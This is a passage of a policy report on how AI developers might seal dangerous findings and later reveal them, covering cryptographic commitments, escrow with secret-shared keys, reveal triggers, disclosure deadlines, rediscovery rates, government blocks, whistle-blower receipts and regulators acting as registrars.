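These rights are of little use if the developer holds the only copy of the file. It can refuse to open the file, lose it, or go bankrupt and leave it to a buyer who never agreed to honor these rights. A court could order the developer to hand over the file and use the hash to check that it was the right one, but could not recover a file that no longer exists.

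*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes *software escrow*, a standard way for businesses to protect themselves when they depend on a program somebody else wrote for them. The programmer deposits the source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the programmer goes bankrupt or another agreed event occurs.

An escrow copy of a withheld finding works the same way, but somebody has to check it on the day of the deposit. Otherwise the developer could hand over encrypted noise, and nobody would notice until they needed the file. The check could go like this:

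1. The developer encrypts the sealed file and its nonces with a new random key and gives the encrypted package to a custodian.
2. On a computer with no network connection, a program that both sides have inspected decrypts the package, recomputes the commitment and compares it with the one in the register.
3. The program reports only "match" or "no match", and the two sides wipe the computer together.

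The custodian then knows the copy is the right one without having read it, but doesn't know whether it contains anything worth keeping. Each file should have its own key so that opening one doesn't expose the others.

### Who should be able to open it

| Who can open the file | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | There is no extra copy to steal | It can refuse, lose the file or go out of business |
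| The registrar alone | Opening is quick and simple | One bribe, break-in or mistake exposes the file |
| Several custodians together | No single custodian can leak or block it | They are slower, and one cause may affect them all |
| The affected party | It can start repairs at once | It may want to hide its own mistake |
| A court | It can punish a refusal | It is slow, and somebody has to bring a case |

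The affected party should usually be able to read the file early but should not control its publication. For example, a software company whose product has an embarrassing flaw would benefit from keeping the file sealed permanently. A weakness in widely used encryption affects nearly everyone, so the protocol would have to name a few organisations to act on everyone's behalf.

A court is most useful as a backup. It can settle a dispute over whether the developer has broken its promise, but few judges could tell whether a method of attack is still dangerous, and a lawsuit might take longer than the secret lasts.

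Several custodians are usually the best choice for the escrow copy. Each can hold a piece of the key, so that nobody can open the file alone.

### Splitting a key among five custodians

*Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split a key so that any three of five custodians can rebuild it while any two learn nothing. Suppose that the key is 42. (A real one would have up to 78 digits.) The developer picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and uses them to draw a curve:

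f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

The first custodian receives f(1), which is 52. The others receive f(2) = 68, f(3) = 90, f(4) = 118 and f(5) = 152. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, and the key is its height at x = 0. The first three custodians can calculate it directly:

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Two custodians cannot recover the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both their points. Real systems keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so that two shares do not reveal even the approximate size of the key. The developer could still cheat by giving out shares that do not all lie on the same curve. The custodians should therefore try all ten possible groups of three when they check the escrow copy.

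The number of shares needed determines how the protocol balances two risks. Suppose that each custodian has a 90% chance of being reachable when the time comes, and a 5% chance of being corrupt:

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that enough custodians are reachable | Chance that enough are corrupt to open the file secretly |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
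| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of the five custodians to open a finding is a good compromise. A single custodian would have only a 90% chance of being reachable and a 5% chance of being corrupt, so the 3-of-5 split is both more reliable and less vulnerable to corruption. Three corrupt custodians could also block an opening by refusing to take part, because the remaining two could not rebuild the key.

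These figures assume that the custodians fail independently, which is optimistic. If all five are in the United States, one government order could stop them all from opening the finding. If such an order has a 5% chance, the chance of a successful opening falls from 99.1% to 94.2%. If there is also a 1% chance that all five use software with the same exploitable flaw, the chance of a secret opening rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding five more American custodians with the same software would barely change either figure. The developer would do better to choose organisations with different software, funders and governments.

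Secret sharing controls only who can decrypt the file. Once three custodians have decrypted it, any of them is technically able to publish it. Contracts and laws determine who may publish the finding or forbid its publication, and the risk of a leak is lower when fewer people see the plain text. The developer can reduce that risk further by encrypting each part of its Merkle tree under a separate key, so that custodians can open the claim statement without decrypting the task set.

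### Releasing a file on a condition

Software escrow is one of several arrangements that Ayres and Unkovic call information escrows. In each, somebody deposits information with a trusted agent, who passes it on only under conditions fixed in advance. Their main proposal is the *allegation escrow*, which they developed for sexual harassment. A victim who fears being the first to accuse a powerful person can deposit a confidential complaint. The agent forwards it to the authorities only after receiving an agreed number of other complaints about the same person. Depositors don't know whether anyone else has complained, so complaints that describe similar behaviour are more credible than accusations that follow a public one.

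A deposit may also stay sealed forever if the condition for opening it is never met. Ayres and Unkovic describe how Nebraska let litigants in lawsuits over money deposit secret settlement offers. An agent would announce a deal only if the two sides' offers overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers but settled only one case, apparently because the other side seldom made an offer. Cybersettle, a commercial service based on the same idea, reported handling more than 250,000 cases, so the idea can work when both sides take part.

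AI developers can use these escrows to guard against a change of mind. Ayres and Unkovic describe people who deposit a message for release after their death, partly because they might lose the will to reveal it themselves. Similarly, a developer's managers may sincerely intend to open a file in 2029, but their successors may not. If custodians hold both the file and the instructions for opening it, the successors cannot quietly drop the plan.

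The other approach is to leave the agent little discretion. A clerk can confirm that a company has gone bankrupt or that a date has passed, and a software time-lock can release a file on a set date. But deciding whether most banks have replaced a weak encryption method takes expertise. *Smart treaties* (2025) similarly concludes that agreements between countries that are meant to enforce themselves through software would still need a trusted third party to arbitrate. A protocol for dangerous findings should therefore keep the custodians' job clerical and give the difficult judgements to a separate group.

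Some escrows use the threat of release to enforce a promise, but copying them for dangerous findings would be reckless. Ayres and Unkovic mention a Denver addiction clinic where patients wrote letters confessing to drug use, which the clinic would send if they relapsed. A doctor's letter might go to the medical licensing board. The threat works because the release mainly hurts the person who broke the promise. Custodians could not credibly threaten a developer this way, because releasing a method for making a pathogen more dangerous would mainly hurt other people.

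### Opening a file step by step

Arms-control researchers have considered what to do when one side wants a full account that the other thinks is dangerous to give. For example, the United States wanted North Korea to list its nuclear sites early in any disarmament deal. North Korea had reason to fear that American forces would use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks collapsed.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it gradually:

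1. North Korea divides its map into a grid of 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next.
2. For every point, it writes down what is there and makes a commitment to the answer. It probably has 100 to 200 relevant sites, so nearly all the answers are "nothing".
3. It combines the commitments in a Merkle tree and gives the United States only the root.
4. As the talks progress, it opens one site at a time, and inspectors visit to check the entry.

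Each site's entry has two layers. North Korea first reveals the site's type, location and status, and reveals the number of warheads or the amount of plutonium only shortly before an inspection. If the United States sees something suspicious elsewhere, it sends the coordinates and North Korea shows whether it had declared a site there. The inspectors make a special visit if it had not, but otherwise they can wait until that site is due for inspection.

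The order of inspection affects how soon false entries are found. Suppose 5 of 100 declared sites have false entries. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 68% chance of finding at least one, but if North Korea chooses the order, it can leave all five until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sites at random would give the Americans more confidence, though North Korea may prefer to begin with sites that are already known.

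An AI developer could make a similar grid of models and dangerous skills. Twenty models and fifty skills would give 1,000 entries. Each entry would contain either a finding or one of two labels, "tested, nothing found" or "not tested". An auditor could ask about any combination, and the developer could not invent an answer when asked. This would help to prove that the developer had not left out an awkward result. It would not work for new attack techniques, because nobody can list those in advance.

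As inspectors do in the nuclear design, the auditor could also supply a random number for the developer to include in each entry. A timestamp shows only that an entry existed by a certain date, and the auditor's number would show that it was completed after the number was issued. This would stop a developer from passing off last year's reassuring file as this year's.

Random inspection can work without a treaty. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that a country could limit its missiles unilaterally and regularly prove that some silos are empty. Public random numbers would help pick the silos, and satellites would photograph them. A developer could likewise seal its files first, then use a newly drawn public random number to choose which ones an auditor reads.

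The comparison has limits. Despite its name, the North Korean escrow gives no outsider a copy, so North Korea could stop opening entries at any time. Each step could earn it a concession, which would give it a reason to continue, whereas an AI developer usually gains little from opening a file. Physical evidence also makes the nuclear design stronger. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that its own system for tracking warheads would still need on-site inspections. A missile base is hard to hide from satellites, but a developer can delete a test result without leaving comparable physical evidence.

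### When a government blocks the reveal

Publication cannot be undone, which is a reason to let someone forbid it. Governments can already do this in several ways, each of which would affect a promised reveal differently.

**Secrecy orders** apply to patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention if publication would be "detrimental to national security". Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that the law can cover encryption inventions, and that the patent office may find such an application acceptable but will not grant the patent. Only about 50 of the 600,000 applications each year end in a secrecy order, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

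Most secrecy orders last a long time. An order expires after a year unless the government renews it, which it usually does. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that 5,680 orders were in force at the start of the 2017 fiscal year and that the government lifted only 28 during it, about one in 200. Of the 132 new orders that year, 39 covered inventions by private individuals or companies in which the government had no property interest. The Federation has also pointed out that the criteria for issuing an order are secret, so an inventor cannot easily tell what would trigger one. A developer can avoid this particular law by not applying for a patent. If it applies and receives an order, it can leave its hash on the register but cannot open the file on time.

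US officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because the law treats it as secret even when a private citizen works it out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings on encryption therefore should not have become classified merely because the companies reported them to the NSA, though the agency's own analysis could be classified. A developer should keep its sealed file separate from anything the government adds. Otherwise, the developer may lose the right to publish its own work.

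That separation may become harder to maintain. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. People with clearances commonly agree to let the government review what they publish. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that the agency also wants a first look at significant findings. This would let the agency read findings early and, combined with clearances, could let it block their publication.

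**Export control** could stop a reveal most abruptly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

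The order came in a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chip technology, but had never sent one this broad. A senior official told Congress in July that no other agency had to review the letter first (S&P Global, 2026). The order may have exceeded the department's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives its weights or source code, and so may not have received an export.

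That argument would be weaker for a sealed finding, because opening the file gives readers the technical details themselves. If the developer needed a licence before showing them to any foreigner, it could not publish them to the world. Export rules make an exception for material that is already widely available, but a developer would take a serious legal risk by publishing a controlled finding to qualify for it.

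Foreign custodians also create a problem. Harvard Law Review quotes the regulator's view that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it, so giving a foreign custodian one share of the key might be permissible. But foreigners who together held three shares could read the file. If there are five custodians and opening the file takes three shares, any split between Americans and foreigners has a drawback. Either Americans hold at least three shares and one US order can block the opening, or foreigners do and can open the file without American consent.

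**Informal requests** may be the most common form of control. VandeHei was unsure whether every laboratory had agreed to the government's request to pause its work on encryption. Faisal says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all agreed, Anthropic as early as October. In the version Anthropic published, the two companies behind the joint statement also describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when". None of this shows that officials forbade them to publish anything, but a company that has seen the government cut off a rival's products by letter may not feel free to refuse a request.

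A protocol should disclose a lawful order to keep a file closed rather than try to defeat it, because the government may be right about the danger. When a file is due to open but stays closed, the register should list who blocked it, under what power and until when. If the law forbids publishing those details, the register can still mark the file as overdue. A developer that agrees to an informal request for delay should publish the same details, and should let the delay lapse unless the official who asked for it renews it in writing. Judging from the patent figures, renewal will probably soon become automatic, so after a year or two the official should have to convince someone outside the agency that the delay is still needed. The hash and the escrow copies remain valid throughout, and the custodians can open the file as soon as the block ends.

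### The employee who thinks a finding is being buried

Employees may be the only people who know that a developer has left a finding off the register or is keeping a file closed for no good reason. But letting every employee publish would be too dangerous, since one angry, bribed or mistaken person could release an attack. Employees instead need a way to get an authorised outsider to read the file.

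If the file is already on the register, the employee does not have to copy anything dangerous. They only need to tell the outsider which entry to open and what it should contain. The outsider can ask the custodians to decrypt that entry and see whether the complaint is justified.

The developer could also give each dissenter a receipt. When someone writes a signed objection, the developer adds a separate copy of it to the Merkle tree and gives the dissenter the nonce and the few hashes needed to prove that the copy is in the tree. The dissenter can then check that the objection went into the file, and can prove it later even if the developer denies it. The receipt reveals nothing about the rest of the file.

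An employee whose employer never sealed the finding can at least write a dated account and have an independent service timestamp its hash. The timestamp would refute a later accusation that the employee made up the account after an accident, though it would not prove that the account is true. The hash discloses nothing, but keeping the account may breach the employee's contract.

Ayres and Unkovic suggest that allegation escrows could protect whistle-blowers, because the first person to complain about an employer often faces the worst retaliation. They think such escrows are most useful when more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing. This seriously limits their use for withheld findings, which developers share with as few people as possible. Suppose each person who knows about a withheld finding independently has a 30% chance of depositing a complaint, and the escrow agent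 forwards complaints only after receiving two. The agent then has a 58% chance of forwarding them if six people know about the finding, but only a 9% chance if two do.

For the most closely held findings, the agent should therefore respond to a single complaint by having someone read the file rather than publishing it. Ayres and Unkovic would in any case let anyone who has deposited a complaint go directly to the authorities without waiting for a second one.

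## What should force a finding open

An employee's complaint can get a sealed file read, but most files will never receive one. A protocol therefore needs reveal triggers, events that force files open. A trigger should be visible to outsiders and hard for the developer to cause or prevent, and the file should be safe to open when it occurs.

Each of the six obvious candidates has a weakness:

| Trigger | Can outsiders see it? | Can the developer steer it? | Is it safe to open the file then? |
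|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Yes | Only when choosing the date | Not if repairs are late |
| A completed fix | Often not | Yes, if it makes or judges the fix | Usually, once users have installed it |
| Independent rediscovery | Only if the finder reports it | It can deny that the findings match | Usually, if the method is already public |
| An incident | They see the harm but may not know the cause | It can deny the connection | Sometimes, but the harm has begun |
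| The developer's public use of the claim | Yes | Yes, by staying silent | Not necessarily |
| A registrar's order | Yes, if the registrar publishes it | Only by influencing the registrar | That depends on the registrar's judgement |

A trigger can require the developer to reveal only part of the file, or to show the file to only a few readers. An incident may be a very good reason to let a health agency read about a method, even if it would be a bad reason to publish the method.

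### Deadlines and fixes

People who report software flaws have the most experience with fixed disclosure dates. A deadline is easy to check, but it can pass before the flaw is fixed. In 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*.

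CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, accepts that risk in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It normally publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. In its experience, people who find flaws otherwise feel they have to publish them to force vendors to act.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic also changed their rules within four days of each other in November 2026. Project Zero's new policy is in Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), and Anthropic's is in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

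| Policy | Deadline after the report | Does a fix change the date? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Yes, it could add 30 days for users to install the fix |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days | No |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | No |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | No |
| Anthropic, for flaws it reports before 2027 | 90 days | Yes, full details usually follow 45 days after a patch |
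| Anthropic, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45 | Yes, full details usually follow 30 days after a patch |

Project Zero and Anthropic both attribute the change to AI. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic says it based its old window on the assumption that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw, and that this is no longer true. Project Zero is moving in stages because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline.

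A developer could use the exceptions to influence a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and lets Anthropic adjust dates in "extenuating circumstances". The shorter deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, so a company with a similar policy could avoid those deadlines by leaving a finding unreviewed. The new text also keeps the two clauses that Garrity found contradictory.

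Project Zero's experience is a reason not to use a completed fix as the trigger for disclosure. Its staff often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, particularly when the code ran on the vendor's own servers. Some vendors now switch off the faulty feature instead of repairing it, which makes agreement even harder. Project Zero will continue to track fixes but no longer uses them to set the disclosure date.

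There is still a case for coordinating the patches themselves. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that if AI can quickly turn a patch into an attack, it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same time. He also points out that some programs update themselves while others take months of planning to update, so one deadline may not suit them all.

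A weakness in encryption has no clear repair date because systems adopt the fix at different times. A protocol could instead require disclosure once adoption reaches a threshold that outsiders can measure, such as 95% of connections to major websites using the new cryptography, or on a fixed date if that comes first.

Outsiders also need to know the deadline. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero began publishing the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Anthropic gave no such dates for its 15 hashes in April. For a sensitive finding, the register could show only the deadline.

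### How soon others find the same thing

Keeping a finding secret does less good once somebody else has it, so a sensible deadline depends on how often people rediscover findings. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the rediscovery rate for software flaws.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the cryptography library OpenSSL. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them, and the rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15–20% were rediscovered within a year, according to Naked Security. Herr and colleagues lowered their estimate after discovering that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

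*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined a rarer sample of more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret along with the means to exploit them. A quarter became public within 18 months and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. RAND put the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw at about 5.7% a year. That is hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years that Flashpoint quotes from RAND's press release, which would mean that about 13.5% of the flaws stopped being secret each year.

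The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among flaws reported to vendors, while RAND tracked unreported flaws. Neither could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both probably underestimated rediscovery.

Evidence from 2026 points to higher rates. Bagnall estimates that Samba receives maybe a third of its valid security reports more than once. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, describes independent groups using AI to find the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Project Zero compared an AI system with a *fuzzer*, a program that tries to crash software by feeding it generated inputs (Groß, 2026, *Fuzzers vs. AI*). Over six months, 25% of the flaws the two found in Chrome's JavaScript engine overlapped. Groß thinks that figure is too low, and the overlap was about 60% in dedicated experiments.

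One result seems to point the other way. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the company Echo ran three leading models on the same code and that only one of the 121 issues they found was common to all three. Two models found another 20, and a single model found each of the remaining 100. But a developer needs to know how many of its own findings somebody else has. The three models made 143 findings between them, counting shared issues once for each model:

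100 + (20 × 2) + (1 × 3) = 143

Of these, 43 (30%) were also found by another model. So Echo's result is close to Bagnall's estimate, even though the headline suggests the opposite.

Cheap models can repeat much of this work if given the right files. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten small or inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that Aisle's AI had discovered. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts at each, and the ten models together found 85. Aisle, which ran the test, has an interest in showing that nobody needs an expensive model. A real attacker would also have to find the right files.

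Individual flaws vary widely around these averages. In one version of Aisle's test, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found 11 others, nine of which were in C code. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six bugs connected with Mythos Preview. In 18 attempts that cost $61 in total, GPT-5.5 found three of the bugs but never the other three. Flaws that are still secret after the first few months are therefore likely to be the ones that are hard to find, and they may stay secret much longer, at least until a better model comes out.

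Suppose that others have the same chance *p* of independently discovering a sealed finding in every period. The chance that it is still secret after *n* periods is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After two years, that chance is 0.85², or about 0.72, if *p* is 15% a year, and 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.004, if *p* is 50% a quarter.

| Chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until half are gone |
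|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.7% a year | 99% | 94% | 89% | 11.8 years |
| 15% a year | 96% | 85% | 72% | 4.3 years |
| 30% a quarter | 70% | 24% | 6% | 5.8 months |
| 50% a quarter | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 3 months |

The 2017 studies support something like the top two rows. Ordinary software flaws may now be closer to the third, if the 2026 overlaps are typical of a three-month embargo. But none of the 2026 figures is a true rate over time, and there is almost no data for attack techniques. Schrottenloher matched Google's secret circuits in two months, but that is only one case.

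### When waiting stops being worth it

Keeping a flaw secret gives defenders time to repair it, but leaves everyone else unwarned if an attacker already knows about it. Four quantities determine which matters more:

- *D* is the harm that attackers would do if the developer published today.
- *r* is the share of the remaining vulnerable systems that defenders will repair in the next month.
- *H* is the harm that an attacker who already has the secret would do in that month and that publication would prevent.
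- *P* is the chance that an attacker has it.

Another month of secrecy saves about *r* × *D*, because fewer systems will be vulnerable when the file opens. It costs *P* × *H*. The developer should therefore stop waiting when

*P* > *r* × *D* ÷ *H*

Suppose publication would do $100 million of harm today, defenders repair 10% of the remaining systems each month, and an attacker who secretly knew the finding would do $40 million of preventable harm a month. Waiting does more harm than it prevents once *P*, the chance that an attacker has rediscovered the finding, passes 0.1 × 100 ÷ 40, or 25%. If attackers rediscover 15% of such findings a year, *P* reaches 25% in 21 months. If they rediscover 50% a quarter, it does so in 38 days, about as long as the new deadlines.

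But most people who rediscover a flaw are not attackers. If only one in five is, the 38 days become about six months. Attacks on flaws that AI has found are still fairly rare. VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14 (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*).

A flaw that is twice as harmful doubles both *D* and *H*, so the threshold stays the same. This supports Silvanovich's argument that severity should not affect deadlines because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for severe flaws, which may still make sense as a way to get maintainers to repair those first.

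If a vendor ignores the report, *r* is zero and even a small chance that an attacker has the flaw is a reason to publish. But *H* includes only harm that publication would prevent. If people cannot act on the published finding, *H* is close to zero and there is little reason to publish. A warning that leaves out the method can also reduce *H*, because people can protect themselves while the file stays sealed.

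Rediscovery also works as a trigger, but somebody has to decide whether two findings match. Simecek and colleagues counted two reports as a match only if they described the same faulty code, cause, opportunity for the attacker and effect. That strict test would suit a protocol for software flaws. For an attack technique, readers with access to the sealed file could compare the main idea and the computing power required. The developer should not decide alone, because it could deny a match to keep an embarrassing file closed.

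Comparing submissions with the sealed finding could leak information, because an attacker could keep submitting guesses until one matched. The readers who make the comparison should therefore consider only submissions with a working demonstration or a complete proof. They should also keep the result private while the method could still do harm, because opening the file would confirm to attackers that a rival's published idea works.

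### Incidents, public claims and orders

Current policies already treat an attack as a trigger for disclosure. Anthropic aims to disclose a flaw within seven days if attackers are using it, with up to seven more if a maintainer is actively working on a fix. For most withheld findings, the difficulty is linking an attack to the finding. Investigators may know that someone has stolen data or spread a disease, but not that a sealed file describes the method. A developer that suspects a match should have to tell the investigators immediately, and investigators should be able to ask the custodians to check for one. This can happen in private, so the readers don't have to decide during an emergency whether publication is safe.

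The most neglected trigger is the developer's own use of a sealed finding. If a company tells legislators that its sealed biology results show why smaller rivals need a licence, it is using the finding to gain an advantage while denying those rivals the chance to check it. Whenever a company cites a sealed finding in lobbying, in marketing or to justify a model release decision, a protocol could require it to open its claim statement within 30 days and let independent readers see the evidence. Under this rule, Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview would have obliged it to show independent readers the evidence straight away.

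The developer can avoid this trigger by saying nothing. Discouraging marketing is acceptable, but a rule that applied to every public statement could also discourage useful warnings. Warnings that tell people how to protect themselves should therefore be exempt, unless the developer later uses them to promote its products or the laws it prefers.

A registrar's order can deal with cases nobody foresaw, such as a developer about to go out of business. It is also the easiest trigger to abuse, since a registrar under political pressure could order an opening too early or never order one. The registrar should have to publish its reasons and should usually start by ordering a private reading, because a mistaken publication can't be undone.

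### Findings with no fix

Some findings may never be safe to publish. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous could still work in fifty years. A general way round the safeguards of AI models is slightly different, because companies can improve the models on their own servers but cannot recall the ones that people have downloaded. There are four options:

| Option | What the public can check | Main weakness |
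|---|---|---|
| Never open the file | Only that the commitment exists | The file could contain anything |
| Show it to vetted readers | Their signed verdict | A reader may leak it or defer to the developer |
| Open only the claim statement | What the developer claimed, and when | The wording may help attackers |
| Renew the secrecy at intervals | The reasons for each renewal | Renewal may become automatic |

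Vetted readers are the most useful option in the early years because they can judge the evidence and some of them can act on it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for AI developers to tell each other about significant risks in their models and ways to reduce them. If one developer told the others about a way round safeguards, this could protect many models at once, though rivals may be too polite or too hostile about one another's findings. CERT/CC tells trusted vendors, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure about flaws before publication, and doesn't promise to publish everything it receives. The readers of a biological finding should similarly include people who don't work for AI companies.

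The developer can often reveal the claim statement later. If it names a dangerous step, the developer should seal a less detailed version alongside it and ask the readers to confirm that the two agree. "The model outperformed experts at finding errors in one class of laboratory work" reveals much less than the full statement but is still precise enough that it could prove false.

The developer can then keep the rest closed by applying for renewal, say every two years. Each time, it would have to explain in writing whether anyone has published the method, whether freely available models can now supply it, and whether a vaccine or other defence has reduced the danger. As with official requests for delay, an outsider should decide whether the explanation is good enough. If the developer doesn't apply in time, the file should go to the vetted readers and not to the public, because a missed deadline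 doesn't make the method safer to publish.

A commitment that nobody will ever open is very weak evidence. Suppose a false claim would earn a developer $10 million and getting caught would cost it $100 million. Lying is profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 10%, and that chance is close to zero if nobody can open the file. The commitment deters lying only if someone is allowed to read the file, even if the public never does.

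A sealed finding can gain some credibility when readers open others. If 10 of a developer's 40 sealed findings are exaggerated and readers open four at random, they have a 70% chance of opening at least one of the ten. The developer doesn't know which findings readers will open, so it has a reason to be honest in all 40.

### When the developer misses a trigger

Anthropic has missed some of its own deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten overdue findings and warned that another 168 would reach the 90-day limit within a month. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws that were past the limit. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and promised to publish the reports after that. The announcement does not give the number of overdue flaws.

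The extra time may have helped users, since some maintainers had probably not finished their repairs. But Anthropic gave itself the extension, months late, and faced only criticism. A protocol should specify in advance what happens if someone misses a date.

At a minimum, a register should **publicly mark overdue files**. Its software can do this the day after the deadline, without anyone having to accuse the developer. The register should also show how many files each developer has opened on time, because two late files out of 40 suggest an oversight, while 30 suggest that the promises mean little. The mark works only if people care about it, so journalists and legislators could ask about overdue files whenever a developer announces another alarming result.

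**A penalty** gives the developer a stronger reason to act, but a large fine for every unpublished file might lead it to publish a method that it ought to keep secret. The penalty should apply only when the developer neither opens the file nor submits it to the readers with a reason for delay. The developer could pay a deposit when it makes the commitment and lose part of that deposit for each week that it does neither. It should also have to stop using the claim in lobbying and marketing until it does one or the other.

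**Escrowed release** is the only one of these remedies that opens the file. Once a deadline has passed, the custodians can decrypt the escrow copy without the developer's help. They could publish a finding about a software flaw that maintainers have patched. They should give a finding about a biological method or an unrepaired weakness in encryption only to the vetted readers, who can report whether the claim was true and whether the delay is justified. If the escrow copy is missing or unreadable, the register should list the claim as unsupported, and nobody should credit the developer for having sealed it.

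## Regulators with legal powers as registrars

A registrar that marks files overdue, orders private readings and keeps deposits needs some power over the developer. Regulators have that power because they can fine companies that ignore them. Several now receive confidential reports about dangerous AI models. Regulators don't yet keep registers of sealed findings, but some could start with little extra work.

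A registrar has to receive commitments or files, date them, store them securely, keep them confidential, check their contents, compel developers to cooperate, and publish enough for outsiders to follow the process.

### What developers already have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents".

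New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

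The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code. Under it, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a *model report* by the time it releases a model in the EU. The report sets out the risks the developer assessed, its test results and its safeguards. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

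| | What the developer hands over | When | Who reads it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months | Emergency office staff who need to know | Nothing about individual summaries |
| California | Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The emergency office or, in urgent cases, a body such as the police | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 |
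| New York | Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
| EU | Model reports | By the model's release | The AI Office | A shortened version, if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk |
| EU | Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Usually nothing |

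California also requires developers to publish a report with each new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they can redact text to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets.

### Which findings the laws miss

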